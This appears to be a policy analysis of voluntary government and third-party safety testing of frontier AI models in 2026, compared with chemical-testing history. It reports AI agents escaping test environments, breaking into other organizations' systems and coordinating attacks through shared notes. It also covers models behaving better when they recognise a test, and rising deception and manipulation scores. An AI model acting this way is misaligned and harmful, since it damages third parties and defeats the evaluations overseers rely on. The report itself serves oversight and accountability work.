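| Anthropic | Since August 2024, later renegotiated | Agreement | Signed |
| Google | Announced May 2026 | Reported by ITPro only | Signed |
| Microsoft | Announced May 2026 | Partnership announced May 2026 | Attended, did not sign |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Announced May 2026 | Reported by ITPro only | Signed |
| Meta | Still negotiating in June 2026 | None known | Signed |
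| Nvidia | None known | None known | Signed |
| Amazon | None known | None known | Attended, did not sign |
| Mistral (France) | None known | None known | Not a signatory |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot (China) | None known | None known | Not signatories |

The participation rate depends on which companies count as leading developers. CAISI has agreements with five of the six companies that Quartz considered major (83%), five of eight if Amazon and Nvidia are included (63%), and five of all 12 in the table (42%). In May, Tom's Hardware reported that every major US laboratory was taking part, which was true only if Meta isn't considered major.

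The prediction was that at least 80% of leading US developers would agree to government testing. Counting six leading developers is reasonable, and five of the six (83%) agreed. The count leaves out Nvidia, which is mainly a chip company. Leaving out Amazon is harder to justify, and including it lowers the rate to five of seven, or 71%.

Meta may have changed its position since June. In August, it was among the companies that met officials and agreed to a voluntary framework for government review, which the White House has not published. If that counts as agreeing to tests, the rate is six of six developers, or six of seven if Amazon is included. The prediction therefore looks right, though only narrowly by some counts.

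The other part of the prediction was that fewer than half of smaller and foreign developers would agree to testing. None of the four foreign companies in the table has a known agreement, which fits the prediction, but four is a small sample and UK AISI has not named all its partners.

The companies outside the United States may not have refused to submit models. Nolan's sources told her that the August framework appeared to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The main models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are open-weight. Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

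A government can test an open-weight model without its developer's help once the model is public. By then, the government can use the results to warn people but not to prevent the release, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Why companies signed or stayed out

The economists' main explanation for volunteering, the threat of a law, has some support here. CAISI announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI one day after reports that Mythos had led the administration to consider compulsory review of models before release. The companies could hardly have negotiated the agreements in a day, but they may have known what officials were considering well before the press did. On June 2, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review instead, which gives officials up to 30 days to examine a model.

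One would expect that sequence if companies volunteered to avoid a mandate, but it doesn't prove that they did. It also can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic signed 21 months earlier.

In the United States, the threat of regulation comes more from the White House than from Congress. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse, while Open Magazine reported that the administration was considering making the Accord legally binding. In Britain, AI minister Kanishka Narayan has defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law requiring it, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

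Government contracts are another possible motive, since the Pentagon was making deals with large technology companies at about the same time. Anthropic's case shows they can't be the whole explanation. In March 2026 the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk because it would not loosen its model's restrictions on autonomous weapons, and the government planned to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic sued but kept its agreement with CAISI, perhaps because it hoped to repair relations or found the tests useful.

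Microsoft said it submits models because good tests show whether its systems work as intended and help it stay ahead of criminal misuse. A company would probably say this whatever its motives, but government specialists do know things about weapons and foreign hackers that Microsoft would struggle to learn elsewhere.

Meta's delay is harder to explain. Officials were pressing it to sign in June, and a spokesperson said the company was working through the details and hoped to sign soon. Meta was known for its open Llama models, so it may have had less practice arranging government access to a closed model like Muse Spark. It kept releasing models, and published its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) on July 9, about two weeks after the spokesperson's comments.

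That report shows what a company can do without a CAISI agreement. Meta tested the new model for hacking, chemical and biological risks, and loss of human control. For some tests it used a version it had not trained to refuse requests, much like the versions other developers give CAISI. In two of these areas, Meta could not rule out that the model without safeguards could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, but it concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The contents page lists third-party red teaming but no government evaluation. This is only weak evidence that no government tested the model, because officials might have asked Meta to keep a test confidential.

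Less than three months later, Meta was the main force behind the Accord. Mark Zuckerberg got the idea while talking with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, then circulated a draft, according to reports in Semafor and Politico that Stan summarizes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. The Accord does not ask for government testing. A company that drafts the rules can leave out requirements it dislikes, but there is no evidence that Zuckerberg omitted government testing on purpose, and administration officials also helped shape the text.

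Reputation probably mattered too. The Accord came after AI models from several developers broke into other organizations' computers, and Huang told reporters that developers were "moving together as one". Chemical companies responded in much the same way after Bhopal.

Microsoft agreed to testing by both governments but did not sign the Accord, whereas Meta signed the Accord while its talks with CAISI were late. Nobody has reported why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Chemical companies were just as inconsistent, so joining one program is a poor predictor of what a company will do in the next.

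### From signing to testing

Outsiders could see that sponsors in the HPV Challenge had delivered only about half of the promised data by July 2007. There is no comparable public figure for AI model testing.

The closest figure to a count of models tested before release is CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but CAISI also evaluates models that are already public and may evaluate the same model more than once. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had announced agreements before that month, so most of the pre-release tests were probably of their models. UK AISI's total of more than 30 models is also not a count of models tested before release.

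Suppose the five companies with agreements released 30 major models over some period. If CAISI tested 15 of them before release, coverage would be 50%, and if it tested 27, coverage would be 90%. Both are compatible with a total of "more than 40" evaluations, since that total could include repeat tests and tests done after release.

Herald Business, a Korean outlet, reported in June that all five companies had already submitted their latest models to CAISI. Quartz, covering the same story, reported only that they had reached agreements. Herald Business also got CAISI's name wrong, so its stronger claim needs confirmation from CAISI or the companies.

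Environmental Defense tracked the HPV Challenge chemical by chemical. An outsider could do something similar for AI by noting which testers each system card names, but would miss any test the developer chose not to mention. CAISI could settle the question by publishing a list of the models it has tested and the test dates, without revealing results.

### Models that stay inside the company

Even a complete list of releases would leave out models that only the developer's own staff use. CAISI has tested some state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased in May 2026, so its work isn't limited to products about to go on sale. But the June order set the government's review for before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, and a model that never leaves the company would not reach that point.

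In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partly working attacks and divided up the work. Officials have asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, but testing at that stage would come too late to prevent an incident like this one.

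## Are voluntary AI tests comprehensive and on time?

Leading American developers test their models for most of the dangers that worry experts, but each company chooses its own tests, and even the most thorough reports have gaps. Developers have published their reports on time more often since 2025, when Google and xAI both released major models without a report. Some of that improvement may not be voluntary, because California began requiring such reports in January 2026.

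### What the system cards cover

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared what nine developers had published about one model each, using evidence available by June 3, 2026. The table condenses its entries for five American companies. The developers assigned the ratings themselves.

| Risk | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta: Muse Spark | xAI: Grok 4.1 |
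|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Unclear whether it crosses the threshold for known weapons, so strong safeguards apply | High, below Critical | Below the warning level | High without safeguards, moderate or lower with them | Similar to Grok 4; no risk level |
| Hacking | Similar to Opus 4.6; no formal threshold | High, below Critical | Above the warning level, below the critical one | Moderate | Well below human experts; no risk level |
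| Automating AI research | Below the threshold | Below High | Below the warning level | Moderate or lower | Not mentioned |
| Deception and loss of control | Very low, but higher than before Claude Mythos Preview | Slightly worse than earlier models, nothing severe | Below the warning level | Moderate or lower | Deception increased; no risk level |
| Manipulating people | Still needs a lot of human direction; no formal threshold | Not mentioned | Below the warning level | Not mentioned | Manipulation increased; no risk level |

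With five companies and five risk areas, there are 25 combinations of company and risk, and the companies addressed 22 of them. The other four developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) gave no details of risk tests in any area, so the share for all nine is 22 of 45, or 49%.

This count treats shallow and thorough testing alike. For hacking, xAI reported results on two published benchmarks. Anthropic used one of them and also asked its model to reproduce 1,507 known software flaws and to exploit the Firefox browser. UK AISI had Anthropic's model attack a simulated corporate network. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI because it uses a system card from November 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, has separate sections on loss of control and manipulation.

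The companies also measured their models against different baselines. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with PhD holders on some biology tests. Google compared its model with human-written solutions on AI research tasks and, in a study of manipulation, with a group that had no AI. Meta mostly compared Muse Spark with other AI models. This comparison can show whether a new model is more dangerous than existing ones, but if they are all dangerous, the new model will look normal.

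Thresholds were often matters of judgment. Anthropic gave two reasons for deciding that Opus 4.7 could not automate AI research. First, the capabilities of Anthropic's models had not been improving at twice the earlier rate for a sustained period. Second, Opus 4.7 did not seem close to replacing senior researchers, which a company officer judged from talking to staff and watching their work. An outsider with the right data could check the first reason, but would have to trust the officer's judgment on the second.

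None of the nine developers reported a human uplift trial for these models. In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without, and the difference in their results shows how much the model helps. This is the closest AI equivalent of an animal test, because it measures the model's effect on what people can do instead of estimating that effect from the model's answers.

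### OpenAI's card, reviewed like a chemical test plan

EPA's reviewers went through a sponsor's test plan one endpoint at a time. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 can be reviewed the same way, using the Future of Life Institute's summary of it.

OpenAI ran its final round of tests on the same version it released, which is the first thing a reviewer would check. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last round of tests, though it described the changes.

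A reviewer would probably accept the biology tests. One has 350 unpublished questions about problems in virology experiments. Another has three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols. Twelve people with PhDs also took the second test, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.5 could design DNA sequences and recognize which proteins would bind to a target. The model beat the human baselines on some of the knowledge tests but stayed below the limits OpenAI had set in advance for laboratory and design work, so OpenAI rated it High instead of Critical. A reviewer would still ask for an uplift trial, and OpenAI has not mentioned a randomized one since its system card for GPT-5.

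To test hacking ability, OpenAI used professional-level puzzles in which the model must find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.5 solved so many that the puzzles can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. OpenAI also ran 34 of the 40 challenges in a benchmark of real software flaws, and 15 simulated attacks on whole networks. The rating below Critical depended mainly on an open-ended test in which the model searched for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. The model did not produce a complete working attack on its own. A reviewer would want to know how much time and computing power the model had, and OpenAI says it allowed a lot of computing.

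The tests of AI research need the closest scrutiny because OpenAI rated this risk below High. Denison made the same point about chemicals, arguing that missing data do the most damage when they support a rating of low concern. OpenAI had the model debug 41 real faults from the company's own experiments, enter 30 data-science competitions, and attempt 20 problems that had each delayed the company's research by at least a day. These tasks are realistic, but with only 20 problems in the last set, one more success raises the score by five percentage points.

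OpenAI tested the new model for misbehavior by having it redo parts of the company's internal coding sessions with simulated software tools. The model acted against its developer's intentions slightly more often than earlier models did, but OpenAI found no severe misalignment. Apollo Research separately tested the model for deception and did not find that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe than the comparison models. OpenAI's safety framework has no formal threshold for this risk.

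On manipulation the card contains nothing, and a reviewer would mark that as a gap.

This is a good submission by the usual standard of HPV test plans, with more new testing than almost any chemical sponsor offered. But outsiders could comment on a chemical sponsor's plan before new testing began, and some sponsors added tests as a result. OpenAI published its choice of tests together with the results, so outsiders' objections could only influence the tests for the next model.

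### Results borrowed from earlier models

AI developers use read-across too. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to its report on Gemini 3 Pro for details of the tests. Google ran new tests on the newer model, which was better at hacking, so in most areas it reused only the descriptions of the tests. In biology, however, Google's evidence on whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory came from an outside trial whose models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, two versions earlier.

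Anthropic ran two uplift trials in biology for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. To assess the risk of misalignment, it reused six possible routes to harm from its analysis of Claude Mythos Preview and added two. It argued that Opus 4.7 resembled Opus 4.6 and was less capable than Mythos Preview, but it also ran new tests of Opus 4.7's ability to act covertly.

Anthropic infers the new model's results from two tested models that it falls between, which is the safer kind of read-across. Google's use of the laboratory trial is weaker because Gemini 3.1 Pro is more capable than the model in the trial, and nobody knows whether the result holds for it.

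Meta reused evidence about one model's safeguards to assess a newer version. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark that spends longer reasoning. Meta tested this version without safeguards and again could not rule out a high risk from chemical and biological weapons. It then relied on the protections it had validated for the original model to reduce the risk. A filter that blocks dangerous questions should work about equally well for both versions, but any answer that gets past it may be more useful to an attacker, because Meta found that the extra reasoning improved the model's dual-use abilities.

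### Scoring companies against their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made in 2023 and 2024, including one to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

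The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

The 53% and the HPV Challenge's 51% measure different things. Denison counted chemicals with final data, while Wang and colleagues counted kinds of conduct for which they found public evidence, so a company that red-teamed every model in secret would score zero. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. The scores also don't show how many models a company tested, or whether it would have done the same without the pledge. They are a fair measure of how well an outsider could check the promises, and in many cases an outsider could not check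 them at all.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on openness using 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The average fell partly because the index used new indicators and newly included secretive companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before.

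The total is a poor guide to safety testing, because many of the indicators cover other subjects, such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. The findings on testing are more useful. Companies published many results but usually too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers. The index also dates quickly. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the index scored Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3, which both had successors by the time it came out in December 2025.

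The AI Safety Index grades companies by expert judgment instead of a checklist. Seven reviewers read the evidence, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and the other four companies an F. The institute describes a C as partial assessment with uneven validity and little outside input.

Judges can notice that a test is weak, which a yes-or-no indicator doesn't show. But their grades are harder to reproduce, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it could not verify what the companies told it. Changes in grades between editions are also only rough evidence. Since the edition announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), Meta's overall grade has risen from D to D+ and xAI's has fallen from D to F, but the institute has also added two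 indicators and a reviewer.

### Late and missing reports

The best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026 are these:

| Model | Released | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | OpenAI said it would not publish one | — |
| Grok 4 | By July 17, 2025 | Last updated August 20, 2025 | At least 34 days, unless there was an earlier version |
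| Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | By June 3, 2026 | Eight weeks at most, possibly none |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | September 1, 2026 | None apparent |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | None |

Google released the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and called it experimental. It had promised governments that it would publish such information. When Fortune (2025) asked about the missing card, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was on its way. Google later published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) with a note that a detailed technical report would follow only once the model was generally available. Millions of people can use an "experimental" model, so the label does little to justify the delay.

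According to Fortune, OpenAI said it did not publish a report on GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". Some makers of orphan chemicals had similarly said that the program did not cover their product. OpenAI did have more capable reasoning models, so its argument has some basis, but this reasoning lets the developer decide which of its models need a report.

Nolan (2025) found no model card for Grok 4 when she wrote *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) shows only the date of its last update, so an earlier version may have appeared in the weeks between the article and that update.

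Google may well have finished its tests before March 25, even though it reported them late. But people were already using the model before the card appeared, and until then nobody outside Google could see what it had tested.

The table doesn't show how often reports are late, since journalists wrote about the 2025 cases because the reports were missing. The delays were short compared with those in chemical testing, but 22 days is still a substantial part of the time a model spends as its developer's best.

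A report published on release day can change afterward. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the GPT-6 Astra card that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it put the new results in an appendix. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after the card's date of June 9. Both companies listed the changes, which is good practice. Publishing on release day also gives outside readers no time to object before release, and they have a lot to read. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* puts that card at more than 200 pages.

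### Two or three weeks for outside testers

OpenAI and Google each told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside tester had before release was more than two weeks but no more than three. The Index has no figure for Anthropic or Meta.

This is a maximum, so other testers may have had much less time. A team that needs a week to set up its tools loses a large part of that time. Neither company's answer included the number of days between the testers' findings and the release, which would better indicate whether the findings could still have changed anything.

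OpenAI also said that outside testers finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely. According to the Index's grading sheets, Meta's outside testers finished before broad internal use, though the Index's summary says that only OpenAI disclosed this timing. If a model is dangerous enough to need outside testing, it is better to finish that testing before staff use the model widely.

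### Changes to company policies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published or revised safety frameworks around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. These frameworks say what a developer will test for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Wildeford thought they were a good start, partly because courts could treat common practice as a standard of reasonable care. He also warned that companies could abandon them with few consequences if competitors moved faster.

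The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous level. Anthropic replaced its promise with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without similar protections.

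*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* quotes Anthropic's explanation that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This free-rider problem is harsher than the one in chemical testing. A chemical company that tested while its rivals did not had to pay for the tests, but an AI developer that pauses alone could lose its place in the market. The explanation is believable, but it also means that the promise is weakest under intense competition, when a developer is most tempted to cut testing short. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

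The pause promises are about what a company does after a bad result, and none of these changes ended testing. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* also says that OpenAI cut the time for safety tests before release, but gives no figures to compare with the two or three weeks of 2026.

Other changes made the companies' commitments stricter. Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its framework since May 2024 and has extended it to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used internally. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for checks on dangerous capabilities throughout a model's life. Anthropic committed to outside audits of whether it follows its own procedures, and Meta described in more detail the risks it looks for. The companies have therefore promised to look for more dangers, but they have committed to less action if they find them.

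### Better than in 2025?

Test reports have become more punctual, judging by the few cases with known dates. Coverage has improved mainly among the companies that used to publish least. Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4 drew criticism for being thin, whereas Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers three kinds of catastrophic risk and also discusses ordinary content safety. xAI released Grok 4 without a card but now publishes cards regularly and covers more risk areas, although it says its Grok 4.5 card is mainly meant to describe what the model can do.

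There is less sign of progress among the leaders. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude 4 Opus, including an uplift trial. The entry for Opus 4.7 a year later lists five kinds of evaluation and no uplift trial. Anthropic may have dropped tests that had become too easy for its models, and it had already examined the more capable Mythos Preview. The testing therefore did not necessarily get worse, but it is hard to say it improved.

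Developers reported more punctually in 2026, but this is weak evidence for voluntary reporting, because California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* now requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated December 31, the day before the law took effect. Some of the progress came earlier, since Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), from November, contained more information than the company's previous cards.

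A developer may also publish promptly but lack a test it needs. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the California law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had published a system card, but had not applied extra safeguards against misalignment that its own framework links to a high hacking risk. It replied that its rules required the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI based that conclusion on indirect tests and its experts' judgment because, it acknowledged, it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

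## Can outsiders trust the results of voluntary AI tests?

Outsiders can trust the results only in part. Government testers take no fees from developers and often get deep access to unreleased models, but no inspectors check their work, and the American testers have stopped publishing their research. Private testers depend on the developer for access and often for payment. Toxicology was in a similar position in the early 1970s, when companies paid private laboratories to test their products and regulators mostly accepted the laboratories' reports without checking them.

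### The fraud at Industrial Bio-Test

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies and at its height did more than a third of the testing in the country's private laboratories.

*Testing fraud* (2005), a background paper by Monsanto, one of IBT's customers, describes how the fraud was discovered. On a routine inspection in 1976, the FDA found that IBT's raw data from pesticide studies did not match its reports. Investigators later learned that staff had replaced dead animals with live ones and fabricated measurements.

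EPA acknowledged that it had by then approved some pesticides using IBT's data, and many of these products needed lengthy retesting. ENSSER, a European network of scientists critical of industry-run testing, says the safety of 15% of US pesticides came into question. In October 1983 a federal court in Chicago found three former IBT officials guilty of mail fraud and making false statements. One of them was by then working for Monsanto, an IBT customer.

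EPA responded with standards for "good laboratory practice", in line with rules the FDA had already adopted. The laboratory must write a protocol before a study starts, then record and explain any departure from it. A named study director is responsible for the whole study. A quality-assurance unit, whose staff take no part in the study, checks the work as it proceeds. The laboratory keeps the raw data and tissue samples in an archive, where government inspectors can compare them with the final report.

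The company selling the product still chose and paid the laboratory. ENSSER objects that governments settled for a quality-management system when they could have set up independent testing. It also objects that the rules don't guarantee good science, which is true, since a laboratory can follow every rule and use too few animals to detect a rare effect. But IBT's main failing was fabrication, and the rules gave inspectors a way to catch it.

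GAO found that each year from 2009 to 2013, EPA inspected 51 to 80 of the roughly 1,400 laboratories that ran studies for pesticide approvals. At that rate, EPA would inspect the average laboratory once every 18 to 27 years, though the FDA also inspected laboratories.

Fraud did not disappear either. In 1991 EPA announced an investigation of Craven Laboratories, in Texas, for allegedly falsifying pesticide data. In May 2024 the agency stopped accepting studies from Palamur Biosciences, an Indian laboratory, because an inspection by India's monitoring authority had raised the possibility of falsified data (EPA 2024). The Indian case shows that inspections can work even when the regulator relying on the data is on another continent.

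### Studies that stayed in the files

Good laboratory practice makes a finished study easier to trust, but it doesn't make a company submit it. Since 1977, TSCA had required companies to tell EPA promptly about evidence of a substantial risk. In 1991 EPA offered a partial amnesty to companies that searched their files for studies they should have reported. These companies would pay $15,000 for each overdue study of effects in people and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million per company.

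More than 100 companies took part, and they sent in more than 10,000 studies.

Not all of these studies were warnings that companies had hidden. Companies had disagreed with EPA about what counted as a substantial risk, and the $1 million limit on each company's total payment encouraged them to send any study they were unsure about. A company with only animal studies would reach the limit at its 167th and pay nothing for the rest. Even so, EPA had not received thousands of studies that companies now thought they might have been legally required to report. The amnesty also depended on that legal duty, because companies were paying to avoid larger penalties.

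AI developers have voluntarily disclosed some bad test results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. These disclosures are a reason to trust the developers, although the organizations whose systems the models entered might have noticed anyway. A company could much more easily keep quiet about a worrying result if the test stayed inside the company.

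### Who chooses and pays the tester?

Developers choose their private testers, much as chemical companies chose IBT and food companies chose the experts on their ingredient panels. A tester paid by its clients can still be honest, and a firm with many clients has a reputation to protect, but having many clients did not keep IBT honest.

A narrow assignment is a more ordinary danger than fraud. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that agrees to examine only a few of a developer's safeguards, tests them properly and writes a favorable report. Every statement in the report may be correct, but customers could still take it as approval of the whole system. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in higher standards. But the problem she describes is real, and it resembles the way chemical sponsors could choose which gaps to fill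 with new tests.

Government testers have a strong advantage here because they don't need the developer's business. They can also use knowledge that private testers lack. For example, the executive order of June 2 provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

But a government tester's superiors might interfere with its findings. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two anonymous former officials. Critics worried that the White House might soften or withhold CAISI's findings to please the technology industry.

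A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar report from The Information, a news website, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. There they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months before, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center.

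Neither story describes anyone changing a test result. Some people also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Its budget is small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also has no permanent director. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in.

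An agency this small and unsettled would struggle to resist pressure. If CAISI cleared a model that the president had praised, an outsider could not tell whether the testers had found no problems or had been overruled. Outsiders would have the same doubt about a private tester whose next contract depends on the developer, so moving the tests into government changes the conflict of interest without removing it.

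OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. This is weak evidence that the tests are useful, because a company that wanted them only for public relations would have little reason to want better ones. The request also raises some doubt about the center's independence, because an agency that needs a developer's political support has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

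### What access does the tester get?

A toxicology laboratory has the chemical itself, so it can check the sample's purity, choose the dose and repeat a measurement that looks odd. An AI tester usually works with whatever version of the model the developer provides. That might be a version with the safeguards removed, as CAISI and UK AISI often get, or only the version that customers will use.

The tester also has to rely on the developer's word that the model it tested is the one that went on sale. Google, for instance, changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of tests, which readers know because Google disclosed it. A laboratory could check whether a company was selling the chemical it had tested by buying some and analyzing it. An AI tester can question the public version and look for differences, but small changes are hard to detect this way.

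Some models can also recognize when someone is testing them and behave better than they would in ordinary use. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, even if the tester was honest and had full access.

Desai argues that an evaluator needs enough evidence to support its conclusions and the freedom to report unwelcome ones. For AI, enough evidence would include complete records of what the model did, how many attempts it had and which tools it could use. These records are equivalent to a laboratory's raw data. A tester that receives only the developer's summary is reviewing a report, roughly as regulators did with IBT.

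### Who may publish?

Testers vary widely in what they publish. The security company Irregular published its own assessment of Meta's Muse Spark, and UK AISI has published findings about models from several developers. CAISI used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, but it stopped. In August, members of Congress began asking why, ABC News reports.

The rules for the government's tests are secret too. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework at the beginning of August. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and a White House official said the framework was ready by its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On September 10, CBS News reported that the White House still had not released the framework.

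Two developers could both announce that they followed the framework, even if one gave the government 30 days with a model and fixed everything the testers found, while the other gave it three days and fixed nothing. Readers who can't see the framework can't tell whether both announcements are true. EPA, by contrast, had published the terms of the HPV Challenge.

On September 9, twenty-eight organizations asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see it before writing a law. They accepted that the government might have to withhold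 parts of it for confidentiality or national security.

Testers have good reasons to withhold some parts. Full publication would let developers train models on the questions and give attackers ready-made methods, and it might reveal to foreign governments what American agencies can and can't detect. Developers may also give more access to a tester they trust to keep trade secrets, and more access generally improves the tests.

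None of this requires the government to hide which models it tested, how long it tested them, or whether the testers raised a serious concern that the developer had not resolved by release. The government might want to wait until the developer has fixed the problem before disclosing such a concern.

Chemical testing shows that results can be credible even when some of the evidence is confidential. The public cannot see a laboratory's protocols and archives, but relies on inspectors who can. A government auditor with security clearance could do the same for classified AI tests. EPA's Inspector General published what happened to every chemical in the children's program. An inspector who did this for CAISI could publish how many models were tested and how many objections were ignored, without revealing any test questions.

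### Who checks the work?

AI testers have no shared equivalent of good laboratory practice, and no inspectorate checks their reports against their records. Some voluntarily follow parts of that practice. OpenAI, for example, set limits in advance for some of its biology tests, which made it harder to reinterpret a bad score afterward.

Fabrication should be easier to prevent in AI testing than it was in chemical testing. A computer can record everything a model does in a test, and the records take up less space than tissue samples. A second team can often repeat an AI test within days, whereas repeating IBT's long-term animal studies took years. If developers kept a copy of each tested version and let another tester rerun a random sample of the tests, they would remove much of the opportunity for fabrication. However, rerunning a test would not help if the test itself was poor.

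A fixed rulebook could also become outdated. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, points out that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a reason to leave specific test questions out of a standard, but a weaker reason to leave out rules on keeping records and disclosing conflicts of interest, which would apply equally well to next year's models.

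The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. The center, an advocacy group that also signed the September letter, thinks such a system could miss the most important sources of risk or the harms that affect people most. A developer could then show a favorable report to a court or a worried customer even though the public was no safer.

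### The Accord's auditors

Under the Accord, each company that signed is supposed to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls work. The controls should cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers during training and after release.

The auditor therefore examines the company's controls, and the model only indirectly. The outside audits of Responsible Care also examined companies' controls, and they had no discernible effect on emissions. An audit under the Accord could be much more demanding. For example, an auditor could stage an attempt by a model to break into another system and see whether the company's monitoring catches it. But an auditor could also only read the company's procedures and interview a few managers.

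The Accord doesn't rule out the second kind of audit. Desai notes that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped it design the controls. She wants auditors to disclose their business relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent review of their work.

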